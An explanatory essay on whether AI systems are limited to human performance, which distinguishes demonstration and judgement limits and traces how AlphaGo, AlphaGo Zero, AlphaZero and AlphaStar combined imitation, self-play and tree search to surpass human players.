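# Is AI bounded by human performance? Imitation, self-play and the case of AlphaGo

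## What does it mean to say that AI is bounded by human performance?

Most AI systems learn at least partly from people. Developers train game-playing programs on records of expert games, language models on text that people wrote, and image classifiers on photographs that people labeled. If all of a system's training data comes from people, it seems that the system can at best match those people, because it has no obvious source for anything better.

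The claim that AI is bounded by human performance is false as a general law. Computers beat the best human players at chess and Go, and Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, was not aware of any well-known game in which they cannot. But the claim does hold under certain conditions, roughly when a system's only guide to quality is what people did or what people can recognise as good. It is much harder to say how often those conditions hold outside games.

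People use the sentence "AI is bounded by human performance" to make several different claims, and evidence against one often has no bearing on the others. We need a few terms to tell them apart.

### One program, several ways to learn

Suppose a program is learning Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board than the other. Its programmer has a large file of games between strong amateurs.

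The obvious way to start is imitation learning, training a system to reproduce what demonstrators did. The programmer feeds in a position from the file, and the program assigns a probability to every legal move. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the move the amateur played gets a higher probability next time, whether or not it was a good move. After some millions of repetitions, the program plays much like a strong amateur.

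*Reinforcement learning* describes building a program to play the online strategy game Generals.io, starting from 347,000 downloaded replays. In many of them neither player was trying to win, and some ran for twenty thousand moves with both sides idle. A program that imitated those games would learn to idle, so the developers kept only 16,320 games, about 9 million moves, all involving strong players.

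Reinforcement learning trains a system without demonstrators, by rewarding the results of its own actions. The Go program plays whole games, and training then makes the moves from its wins more likely and the moves from its losses less likely. But a system that starts without any skill may never earn a reward. A Generals.io program that starts out moving at random almost never captures the enemy general on a full-size board, so it gets almost no signal to learn from. For this reason, its developers began with human replays.

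Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system trains on games it plays against itself or its earlier versions. The opponent is therefore always about as good as the learner, and only computing power limits the number of games.

Before placing a stone, a program that uses search looks ahead through possible continuations and picks the move that comes out best. The same trained program can play with or without search, sometimes at very different strengths, so any claim about how strong it is must specify how much search it gets.

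The best source of rewards is a verifier, a procedure that checks an answer without relying on human opinion. The rules of Go provide one. A proof checker can verify mathematics, and a test suite can verify programs, up to the quality of its tests. People write verifiers, but checking a result can take less skill than producing it. Someone who would lose to either of two Go champions can still count up the board at the end of their game. Much of the argument about human limits depends on this difference.

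Comparing people with programs also takes a common scale. For chess and Go the usual one is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess player Arpad Elo, on which only the difference between two ratings means anything. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

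If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. So a program that takes 76 points from a hundred games against the world champion is about 200 points stronger. The formula has no maximum rating and works the same way above the best human's rating as below it. But large leads are hard to measure. A program with an 800-point lead already has an expected score of 0.99, so a hundred games against the champion would barely distinguish it from a far stronger one.

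### Three claims in one sentence

The most literal reading of "bounded by human performance" is the demonstration limit, the claim that a learner cannot do better than the people whose behaviour it copies. A Go program would refute this claim if it trained only on amateurs' games, with no reward for winning and no search, and earned a higher rating than any of those amateurs. People often cite the victories of AlphaGo, the Go program that passed the best human players, as if they refuted the demonstration limit, but AlphaGo used self-play and search as well as human games. Its victories refute a broader claim, that a system which starts from human data must stay at the human level.

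Suppose instead that the programmer has no rules for scoring the games, only a panel of amateurs who say which of two moves is better, and the program trains on their verdicts. The concern is then the judgement limit, the claim that a learner cannot do better than its human evaluators can recognise. This bound is usually looser than the demonstration limit, because people can recognise good moves that they would never have found. Cunningham attributes this to tacit knowledge, which people use in forming judgements without having conscious access to it, and compares it to the finding that people are significantly better at recognising a word they have seen than at recalling it.

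Refuting the judgement limit would require a case where the panel sees the program's moves beside weaker ones and fails to prefer them, yet the program's moves win more games. Establishing that they win more requires a verifier, or at least some later outcome, that played no part in the training. Without such a check, a system could surpass its evaluators and nobody could show it. Much existing evidence has the same problem. Many benchmarks treat human labels as the correct answers, so, as Cunningham points out, we couldn't use them to tell when computers had surpassed us.

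A third meaning is that AI can only do tasks that people already do, which is a claim about the range of tasks and has little to do with quality. A counterexample would be a task that a system performs but no person performs at any level, with results that someone can check. Cunningham suggests translation between two languages that have no speaker in common, though he knew of no explicit confirmation that a model had done it. He also suggests a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular episode of a particular television show, which seems a weaker example because a good parodist could presumably write one.

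This reading is imprecise because it depends on how finely one divides up tasks. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers in a millisecond, which no person can do, could count as a new task or just as multiplication. A defender of the claim can always choose the coarser description, but then the claim predicts little. A program that plays Go far better than any human is not a counterexample under either description, since people play Go.

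### Better than which human?

"Better than people" is ambiguous too. Cunningham separates four standards for calling a system superhuman. In his setup a group of people and a computer answer the same questions, each question has a correct numerical answer, and the error is the squared distance from that answer, averaged over all the questions. Write a for the correct answer, c for the computer's answer, hᵢ for the answer of person i, and E for the average over questions. The computer's error, E[(a − c)²], then has to be no greater than one of the following:

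- Weak: the average of the individual people's errors, that is, the mean over i of E[(a − hᵢ)²].
- Medium: the error of the averaged human answer, E[(a − h̄)²], where h̄ is the mean of everybody's answers to a question.
- Strong: the error of the best single person, the smallest of the E[(a − hᵢ)²].
- Super-strong: the error that results from taking, on each question separately, whichever person's answer came closest.

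An invented example shows how much these can differ. Three players (Ana, Ben and Cleo) and a program each estimate, for three Go positions, how many points Black will win by if both sides play perfectly from there.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct margin | 10 | 20 | 15 | |
| Ana | 11 | 25 | 10 | 17 |
| Ben | 17 | 19 | 25 | 50 |
| Cleo | 8 | 10 | 16 | 35 |
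| Average of the three answers | 12 | 18 | 17 | 4 |
| Closest answer to each position | 11 | 19 | 16 | 1 |
| Program | 13 | 17 | 18 | 9 |

The program's error is 9. The three players' errors average 34, so it passes the weak standard. It also beats Ana, the best of the three, so it passes the strong standard. But it fails the medium standard, because the players' mistakes are in different directions and largely cancel when averaged, leaving an error of 4. It also fails the super-strong standard, because each player happens to be nearly right about one position.

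The order can reverse with different players, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but keeps the ones that people share. Suppose Ana always guesses 1 point too high, while Ben and Cleo always guess 10 points too high. Their average is 7 points too high, for a squared error of 49, compared with 1 for Ana. The same program now beats the crowd and loses to the best individual. This is why Cunningham says that nobody can rank the medium and strong standards in general.

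Whether the demonstration limit holds depends heavily on the standard. Cunningham thinks imitation alone can easily reach the weak, medium and strong levels, by averaging out noise and combining what different specialists know, and he considers the super-strong level the interesting open case. He supports this with a formal model with five mechanisms, but says he couldn't find much evidence of superhuman performance by imitators, so in 2023 the argument was mostly about what is possible.

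For most purposes, "superhuman" should mean better than the best human at a stated task under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a chess program may beat the champion in five-minute games but lose in five-hour ones. "Human-level" is vaguer. It often means only that a system's performance falls within the human range, which runs from a beginner to the best human and is very wide on many tasks.

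### Ashby's chess-player

The argument is older than machine learning as a field. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, published "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" in 1952. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) responds to a critic who reasons that a designer's machine can select only what the designer made it to select, and so "it can do no more than he can".

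He replied with an analogy to engines. A medieval engineer who knew levers and pulleys could have argued, correctly, that no machine powered by a man does more work than the man puts in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running. His own small effort moves the coal, and the coal then supplies the power, so energy is still conserved.

Ashby thought intelligence could work the same way, because he took it to be mainly selection. Generating possible answers is easy (a noisy vacuum tube can do it), but picking out the right one is hard. A designer can, however, select something else to do the selecting. In Ashby's example, a man wants a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then selects the same plumber by finding Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

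Ashby had also built a machine on this principle, the Homeostat, which consisted of four connected boxes of components with a needle on each. Whenever the needles were not stable at their central positions, the machine changed its internal settings until they were, drawing on about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers. Ashby had specified only what counted as success and had not foreseen which combinations would achieve it.

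Ashby's argument draws its strength from the machine's ability to test its results, but this is also where it is most open to objection. The Homeostat had what would now be called a verifier, which could check a needle's position in a moment. When Ashby turned to social problems, he imagined specifying fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than 10 violent crimes a week, and letting the machine find an organisation of society that met those conditions. Testing an organisation of society takes years, and the conditions may well leave out something that people care about.

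Roger Conant, who edited a collection of Ashby's papers, reports that the 1952 answer to whether a machine can outplay its designer at chess was yes, provided the designer builds it to use information from its own experience. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* makes a similar distinction. It says that a computer can be no better than its designer if the programmer lists all the "good" moves, but can surpass the designer if it works through more alternatives and keeps a better record of successes and failures than the programmer could. People now fear that a pure imitator must be much like the program with the listed moves, though an imitator that copies many players has more to work with than one programmer's list.

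In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program, after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. It started with the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter, with no weights assigned to them. Beating the program's author is a low bar if the author is an ordinary player, and it is far short of beating a champion. But it refutes Ashby's critic, who had made a claim about designers in general.

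The question arose again with language models, which learn mainly by predicting human text. Bowman (2023) argued in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that human performance on a task is not an upper bound, even for models trained mainly to imitate human writing. One reason he gave is that the models train on far more text than any person sees, which gives them more to memorise and perhaps to combine. The other is that developers often add reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that people find helpful without anyone having to demonstrate them. In 2026 the venture capitalist Martin Casado was still arguing that human data caps what models can do.

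The evidence Bowman could cite in 2023 was fairly modest. Language models appeared to be much better than people at guessing the next word of a text, a task hardly anyone practises, and people had taught models some simple tasks that the models then did more accurately than their teachers.

Bowman also compared this added reinforcement learning to the techniques behind superhuman Go. When people rate a language model's responses, however, the reward still depends on human opinion, so the training can take the model past the demonstration limit while the judgement limit remains. In Go the reward comes from the rules, so the program can learn a good move without anyone recognising it as good.

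## How did AlphaGo come to play better than any human?

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google acquired in 2014, built AlphaGo using imitation learning, self-play and search. Earlier Go programs had played no better than good amateurs. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo began with human games and ended up beating top professionals, and DeepMind published enough measurements that we should be able to tell fairly well where in its construction it surpassed human players.

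Go is hard for computers mainly because it has so many possible games. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) puts a typical game at about 150 moves with about 250 choices each, or roughly 10^360 possible sequences. A program that could examine all of them would play perfectly, but no computer will ever do that. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes two ways to reduce the search. A program can consider only a few plausible moves in each position, and it can stop looking ahead before the game ends and estimate who is winning. AlphaGo had a neural network for each job. Its policy network assigned a probability to every legal move, and its value network predicted the result of the game from a given position.

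### Copying strong amateurs

DeepMind first trained the policy network by imitation, to predict the human's move in 29.4 million positions. The positions came from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, between players ranked 6 to 9 dan (dan ranks are for strong players, and higher is better). Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors. On positions held back from training, the move the network rated most likely matched the human's 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier network from another group.

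A network that fails to predict 43% of the moves may still play well in those positions, since strong players often disagree about the best move. But Silver and colleagues found that small gains in accuracy led to large gains in playing strength.

Without search, the policy network trained to imitate human moves had an Elo rating of 1,517 in DeepMind's internal tournament. Zen, a commercial program ranked 6 dan on KGS, had 1,888, and the open-source program Pachi, ranked 2 dan, had 1,298. The network was therefore probably weaker than the people it had copied, all of whom ranked 6 dan or higher, which is consistent with the demonstration limit. One likely reason is that a single blunder can lose a game full of good moves, while the training treated a blunder like any other failure to match the human's choice.

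### Adding self-play

DeepMind then made a copy of the network and improved it through self-play. In each game, the current version played a randomly chosen earlier version, because always playing the same opponent might have taught it tricks that worked only against that opponent. It received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and no reward during the game.

Judging every move by the game's result is crude, since most lost games contain plenty of good moves. But good moves turn up more often in wins than in losses, so over 1.28 million games the network learned to favor them. After a day of this training, the self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network, a lead of at least 240 Elo points. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, even though Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations per move and the network looked ahead at none. An earlier network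 that learned only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

To train the value network, DeepMind needed positions labelled with the results of their games. When it trained the network on the human games, the network largely memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so 160,000 games contain far fewer independent examples than their 29.4 million positions suggest. DeepMind solved this by having the self-play network play 30 million games against itself, almost 200 times as many as in the human data, and taking one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was barely memorising.

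### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo combined its networks using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs had used since the 2000s. It built a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations from the current position. In each simulation, it went down the tree by choosing, in every position s, the move a with the largest Q(s, a) + U(s, a).

Q(s, a) is the average evaluation from all the simulations that have gone through that move so far. U(s, a) is a bonus that encourages exploration:

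U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here P(s, a) is the probability the policy network gives the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has already tried it, the sum is the total number of visits to all the moves available in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. A move with a high probability gets a large bonus at first. The bonus shrinks as the search keeps trying the move, and the choice of move depends increasingly on Q.

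When a simulation reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluated the position in two ways. The value network gave one estimate. The other came from a rollout, in which a much smaller imitation policy played the game to the end. This small policy matched human moves only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full network. AlphaGo averaged the two estimates and used the result to update Q for every move on the path. When time ran out, it played the move with the most visits.

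DeepMind found that the imitation network worked better than the self-play network as the source of P, although it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose from a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. For judging positions, however, a value network trained on the self-play network's games did better than one trained on the imitation network's games. The finished program therefore relied mostly on human games to decide which moves to consider and mostly on self-play to judge how good they were.

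This program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs while running on a single machine. A version running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors beat Fan Hui 5–0 in the formal match, though he won two of the five informal games, which had shorter time limits.

### Lee Sedol and move 37

For the match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind enlarged AlphaGo's networks and began training the value network on games that the full program, including its search, played against itself. DeepMind repeated this several times, so each round of training used games by a stronger player.

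AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the people watching. One commentator thought it was a mistake, and Fan Hui said he had never seen a human play it. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply, and AlphaGo went on to win. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016) recounts that David Silver, who led the project, then looked up the program's calculations and found that it had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Dean explains that this number came from the imitation policy. A program that only sampled its moves from that policy would almost never have played move 37.

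*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) infers from the published algorithm why AlphaGo chose the move. A move with such a low P gets a very small bonus, so AlphaGo can only have chosen it because its Q was very high. Half of Q came from rollouts, but the rollout policy had also learned from human games. The high value therefore most likely came from the value network, which learned from self-play, though the rollouts may have favoured the move too.

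The formula roughly explains why the search tried the move at all. The version that played Fan Hui used c = 5. After 10,000 simulations from a position, an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 100, or 0.05, on a scale where a certain win counts as 1 and a certain loss as −1. After a million simulations, the bonus is 0.5. A long enough search will therefore try moves that an imitator would almost never play.

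The 1 in 10,000 figure is an estimate of how likely a human was to play move 37. It doesn't measure how far AlphaGo had gone beyond humans, though people often treat it that way. Google reported after the match that Lee's 78th move in game four, which won him that game, had the same estimated probability. Unlikely moves are also fairly common taken together. If a hundred of the legal moves in a typical position each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a human would play one of them in about 1% of positions, or once or twice in a 150-move game, and most of those moves would be bad. Move 37 shows that the program could choose a good move its human examples would not have suggested, but we need the match results to judge whether it played better than people.

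Those results were weaker evidence in 2016 than people tend to remember. If two players were equally strong, a given one would win 4–1 or 5–0 over five games about 19% of the time. The next version, AlphaGo Master, settled the question. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals around the start of 2017, and later that year it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

### AlphaGo Zero's loop

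In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a loop in which search improves a neural network and the improved network makes the search stronger.

AlphaGo Zero has one network, whereas AlphaGo had two. The network takes a position s and outputs a pair (p, v). The vector p contains a probability for every move, and v is a number from −1 to +1 that predicts whether the player to move will lose or win. The network's adjustable numbers, written θ, start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

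To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations with the same rule as before, choosing the move with the largest Q + U at each step. P now comes from p, and Q averages the values v of the positions reached. It uses no rollouts. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program scores it by the rules of Go.

The number of visits to each move then gives a new set of probabilities, π:

π_a = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ)

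The temperature τ controls how much the choice of moves varies. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. AlphaGo Zero used this setting for the first 30 moves of a game so that it would see many different positions. After that it used a τ close to 0, which in effect means always playing the most visited move. The program also mixed random noise into P at the current position, so that the search might try even a move to which the network gave a very low probability.

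The two sides play on like this until the game ends and the rules determine a winner. Every position in the game then gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts θ to reduce this quantity, the loss, over the stored positions:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small if the network predicted the right winner. The second term, −Σ_a π_a log p_a, is smallest when p equals π, so minimising it moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices. The third penalises large values in θ, which discourages the network from memorising individual games. Its constant c is set to 0.0001 and is different from the c in U.

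DeepMind checked whether each round of training had helped. Every new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and had to win more than 55% of them before it could take over generating the training games.

### One step with small numbers

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and predicts v = 0.2. The moves are actually worth 0.1, 0.5 and −0.3 to the player, and every simulation through a move returns exactly that move's value. Untried moves start at Q = 0, the exploration constant is 1, and the search runs ten simulations. Every bonus is zero in the first simulation, so we let the search take the most probable move, A. The table gives Q + U for some of the later simulations.

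| Simulation | A | B | C | Move taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.17 | B |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.28 | A |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.30 | B |

The network gives A the highest probability, so the search tries A first. By the third simulation, A's bonus has shrunk enough that the search tries B. It finds a value of 0.5 for B and chooses B again in simulations 4 to 8. The final visit counts are three for A, seven for B and none for C. With τ = 1, this gives π = (0.3, 0.7, 0).

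The search's move probabilities, π, are better than the network's, p. A player who picked moves according to p would get 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.18 on average, compared with 0.38 for π.

Now suppose that the program plays B and eventually wins, so z = 1. Leaving out the small third term and using natural logarithms, the loss is

(1 − 0.2)² − (0.3 log 0.6 + 0.7 log 0.3) = 0.64 + 1.00 = 1.64

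A training step might move the network to p = (0.53, 0.37, 0.10) and v = 0.3, which lowers the loss to 0.49 + 0.89 = 1.38. Without any search, the network would now average about 0.21 in this position instead of 0.18. The new probabilities also lead the next search to try B in the second simulation instead of the third, which leaves more simulations for looking further ahead.

In this sense, training towards the search's choice improves the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as learning to imitate improved decisions that come from planning. The method is still a kind of imitation, but the network learns from the choices the program itself makes after extra computation, and those choices get better whenever the network does.

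The search can be better than the network that guides it because it combines many evaluations instead of relying on one, and many of them are of positions further along in the game, where the outcome is usually easier to judge. This only works if the evaluations are at least partly accurate. If the network had wrongly valued B at 0.5, the search would have moved p just as strongly in the wrong direction. The game's result, z, corrects such errors because it doesn't depend on human opinion or the network's own, and a network that overrates a type of position will keep losing from it.

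*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) gives a more formal account of the improvement. It shows that the visit shares approximate the probabilities that maximise expected value minus a penalty for departing from p. The approximation is poor when there are few simulations. In the example, C ended up with a target of 0 although the search had produced no information about it. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) discusses the proposed remedy of computing the optimal probabilities directly and training towards them. The two targets converge as the number of simulations grows, so the problem should be smaller with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations than with ten.

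Search during training may not be necessary either. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports that the program QZero learned Go through self-play, without human games or search during training. After five months on seven graphics processors, it reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's.

### Three days of training

The first AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games against itself, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours DeepMind had the two programs play 100 games with the same time limits as Lee Sedol's match in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero won all 100, running on 4 TPUs (Google's own chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

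AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what humans know about Go. After three hours of training, it played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. Later it played several corner sequences that professionals use, and later still it came to prefer variations that no one had known. It learned some things in a different order from humans. For example, it had trouble until much later in training with ladders, which are long chases across the board that people learn to read in their first lessons.

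DeepMind's phrase "without human knowledge" needs some qualification, because people supplied the rules and the scoring method, designed the network and tuned the search. They also built in the fact that the board is a square grid on which rotations and reflections don't matter. None of this was advice about which moves are good, the kind of knowledge that could plausibly have held the program at a human level.

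### The same network with human games

To test whether training on human games would have worked as well as self-play, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves of KGS players, and compared it with the self-play network inside a similar program.

The network trained on human games predicted human moves better than the self-play network did. It matched the human move 60.4% of the time on new KGS games and 54.3% of the time on professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network on the professional games. It also played better at first, but the self-play program overtook it within the first 24 hours of training and ended up far stronger.

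So being better at predicting human moves no longer meant being better at winning. Among the imitation networks of 2016, those that predicted human moves more accurately had also played better, because learning to choose the human move usually meant giving up a bad one. A network that is already strong can become less accurate at predicting human moves because it chooses better moves instead.

Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting the winners of professional games, but their table shows a larger mean squared error for that network (0.207) than for the self-play network (0.177). If the table is right, the self-play network predicted the winners better, even though it had never seen a human game.

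The comparison controlled well for architecture, but human and self-play training differed in other ways. The KGS file was a fixed set of amateur games, whereas self-play kept producing new games by an ever stronger player. The human data also included only the move the player chose in each position, while the self-play data included how the search had divided its visits among all the moves. The experiment shows that AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop beats pure imitation of this file. It is much weaker evidence about programs that begin with human games and then continue with self-play.

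### Where the strength came from

The final ratings are more useful for that question. DeepMind trained a second, larger AlphaGo Zero for about 40 days and 29 million games, then held an internal tournament in which every program had 5 seconds per move.

| Player | Human games in training | Search during play | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | no | yes | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
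| AlphaGo Master | yes | yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | yes | yes | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | no | no | not stated | 3,055 |

Only a few games against humans, the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, link the rating scale to human players. DeepMind included them because ratings based only on programs playing one another would have been unrealistically high. The programs were also rated at five seconds a move, much less time than they had in their matches. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) gives 3,877 as the highest rating any human had reached on the site goratings.org by May 2024. That scale isn't identical to DeepMind's, but both are anchored to human players. By this rough comparison, AlphaGo Lee's rating was close to the human record and Master's was about a thousand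 points above it.

Master is the best evidence that a program can start from human data and still surpass human players. According to Silver and colleagues, it used the same architecture, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it began training by imitating human games, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's rollouts and hand-designed input features. It still beat top professionals 60–0. AlphaGo Lee, which also began with imitation, beat Lee Sedol. Starting with imitation clearly did not limit either program to human level, because the later training rewarded winning instead of matching human moves.

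AlphaGo Zero rated 327 points higher than Master, which began by training on human games, and won their match by 89 games to 11, about what the rating formula predicts from that gap. The lasting effect of those human games may explain some of the difference, but the programs' features and rollouts differed too, so the result doesn't isolate one cause. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain the new program's strength by saying that it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Even if human knowledge did constrain Master, the program still played far above human level.

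AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is even weaker evidence that human data does harm, though people often cite it as such. The two programs also had different network designs, and DeepMind measured the effect of design by training several networks on the same self-play games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around another 600. Together, these gains equal most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero, although gains measured in one experiment may not carry over exactly to another.

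The most surprising result is in the bottom row of the table. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing its top-ranked move without looking ahead, rated 3,055. That is professional strength, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, and impressive for a program trained without human games. But the same network with search rated 2,130 points higher, and the Elo formula predicts that the network alone would win about five in a million games against it. Searching for 5 seconds per move raised the network's play from within the human range to far above it.

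AlphaGo's strength came from learning as well as search. Search is only as good as the evaluations it averages, and AlphaGo Zero's network had itself learned from search. DeepMind's tests on the single-machine AlphaGo of 2015 show that the parts were much stronger together than separately. The policy network alone rated 1,517, and search with rollouts but neither of the main networks rated 1,457. Adding the policy network to that search raised the rating to 2,416, and adding the value network as well raised it to 2,890.

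KataGo, an open-source Go program developed outside DeepMind, also learns through self-play and search, and it shows the same pattern. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a paper mainly about KataGo's weaknesses, estimates the network's rating without search at about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 simulations per move, the rating rises to about 3,063, and beyond 128 KataGo plays at a superhuman level. With 512 simulations it reaches about 4,500, more than 600 points above the top human at the time. These figures are rough because they rely on a chain of comparisons between programs and some extrapolation. They imply that between 8 and 512 simulations, each doubling of search added about 240 points on average to the same network's rating.

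## What does self-play need, and where does it fall short?

Go suited self-play unusually well. A computer can simulate its rules exactly and score the final board without help. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, and looking ahead usually gives it a better move than its first choice. Each game takes little enough computation that the program can play millions. Few other tasks have all five properties, and games that lack one or two of them show fairly well how much each one matters.

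### One method for three board games

AlphaGo Zero's method might still have relied on some peculiarity of Go. The rules of Go are the same everywhere on the board, rotating the board changes nothing, and every game has a winner. But in chess, pawns move in only one direction, the two sides of the board differ, and strong players often draw.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from random play. To build it, DeepMind removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that exploited the board's symmetry and had the network predict an average result that takes draws into account. AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, apart from the amount of random noise in its search. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and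 then tested it in 100 games against a leading program, with one minute per move. The opponents in chess and shogi were Stockfish and Elmo, both recent computer champions.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

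These results show that the method works beyond Go, but computers had already surpassed people at chess without AlphaZero's kind of self-play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. It judged positions by features that grandmasters had helped design, and it searched an enormous number of continuations. A program whose judgement comes largely from people can therefore surpass them by applying that judgement to far more positions than they can. Stockfish, which had a similar design, examined 70 million positions per second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000.

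The search also has to suit the evaluations it uses. Traditional chess programs assume that each side will choose its best reply, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. AlphaZero's search averages the evaluations of many positions, which Silver and colleagues argue lets many of the neural network's errors cancel out. This requires the errors to differ from position to position, because an error that the network makes across many related positions would not average out.

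### When a condition is missing

AlphaZero used the rules of chess to work out which position each move would lead to during its search, and to generate its training games. It played about 1,400 games per second. Playing the same number of games on one physical board, at ten minutes each, would take more than 800 years. Tasks such as negotiating a contract or treating a patient happen in real time, so developers have to train programs on far fewer attempts or build a simulator. A program trained in a simulator learns whatever wins there, including tricks that depend on the simulator's mistakes. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model of the game to use in its search, but it still had to play the real game during training.

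If nothing can score the result automatically, people have to judge it, or developers have to train a model to imitate human judgements. The program then gets better at whatever the judge rewards, so it is again limited by how well people can judge.

An opponent at the learner's own level matters because a game with a foregone conclusion teaches very little. We can measure this by the average information in a result. If the learner wins with probability p, this is

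H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A game provides one bit of information when the learner's chance of winning, p, is 0.5. When p is 0.01, roughly a beginner's chance against someone 800 Elo points stronger, a game provides about 0.08 bits, so the beginner needs about twelve times as many games to get the same information. Self-play keeps p near 0.5 as the learner improves.

Self-play needs players that can finish the game, as well as an even match. Two programs that place stones at random on a Go board will eventually fill it, and one will win under the rules. But random play almost never produces a winner in Generals.io, as *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* explains.

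### Starting from human replays in StarCraft

StarCraft II, a real-time war game, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Players gather resources, build armies and fight while seeing only part of the map. Winning depends on thousands of small decisions, and a player acting at random has almost no chance of finding a workable plan.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, published in 2019, began by imitating human replays. It then improved through reinforcement learning against a league of other versions of itself. Some members of the league were trained to find weaknesses in the main programs, because programs trained by ordinary self-play tended to cycle, learning to beat one strategy while forgetting how to beat another.

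DeepMind also ran ablations, which test how much worse a system gets when one part is removed. Versions trained without any human data were far weaker than the full program. Human replays gave AlphaStar a starting point, and later training also penalised it for straying too far from human play. Without that penalty, a program can quickly settle on a few strategies that work against its current opponents and stop trying other human strategies.

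AlphaStar ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players. That put it above nearly all the people it had copied, though it wasn't superhuman in the sense of beating the best human. Human data was close to indispensable, at least with the methods and computing power of 2019, but it didn't limit the program to the level of a typical demonstrator.

### Partners with different conventions

Go also suits self-play because it has exactly two players and one's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, there is a strategy that guarantees the best result a player can be sure of against any opponent. A program that found this strategy through self-play would not need to know anything about people.

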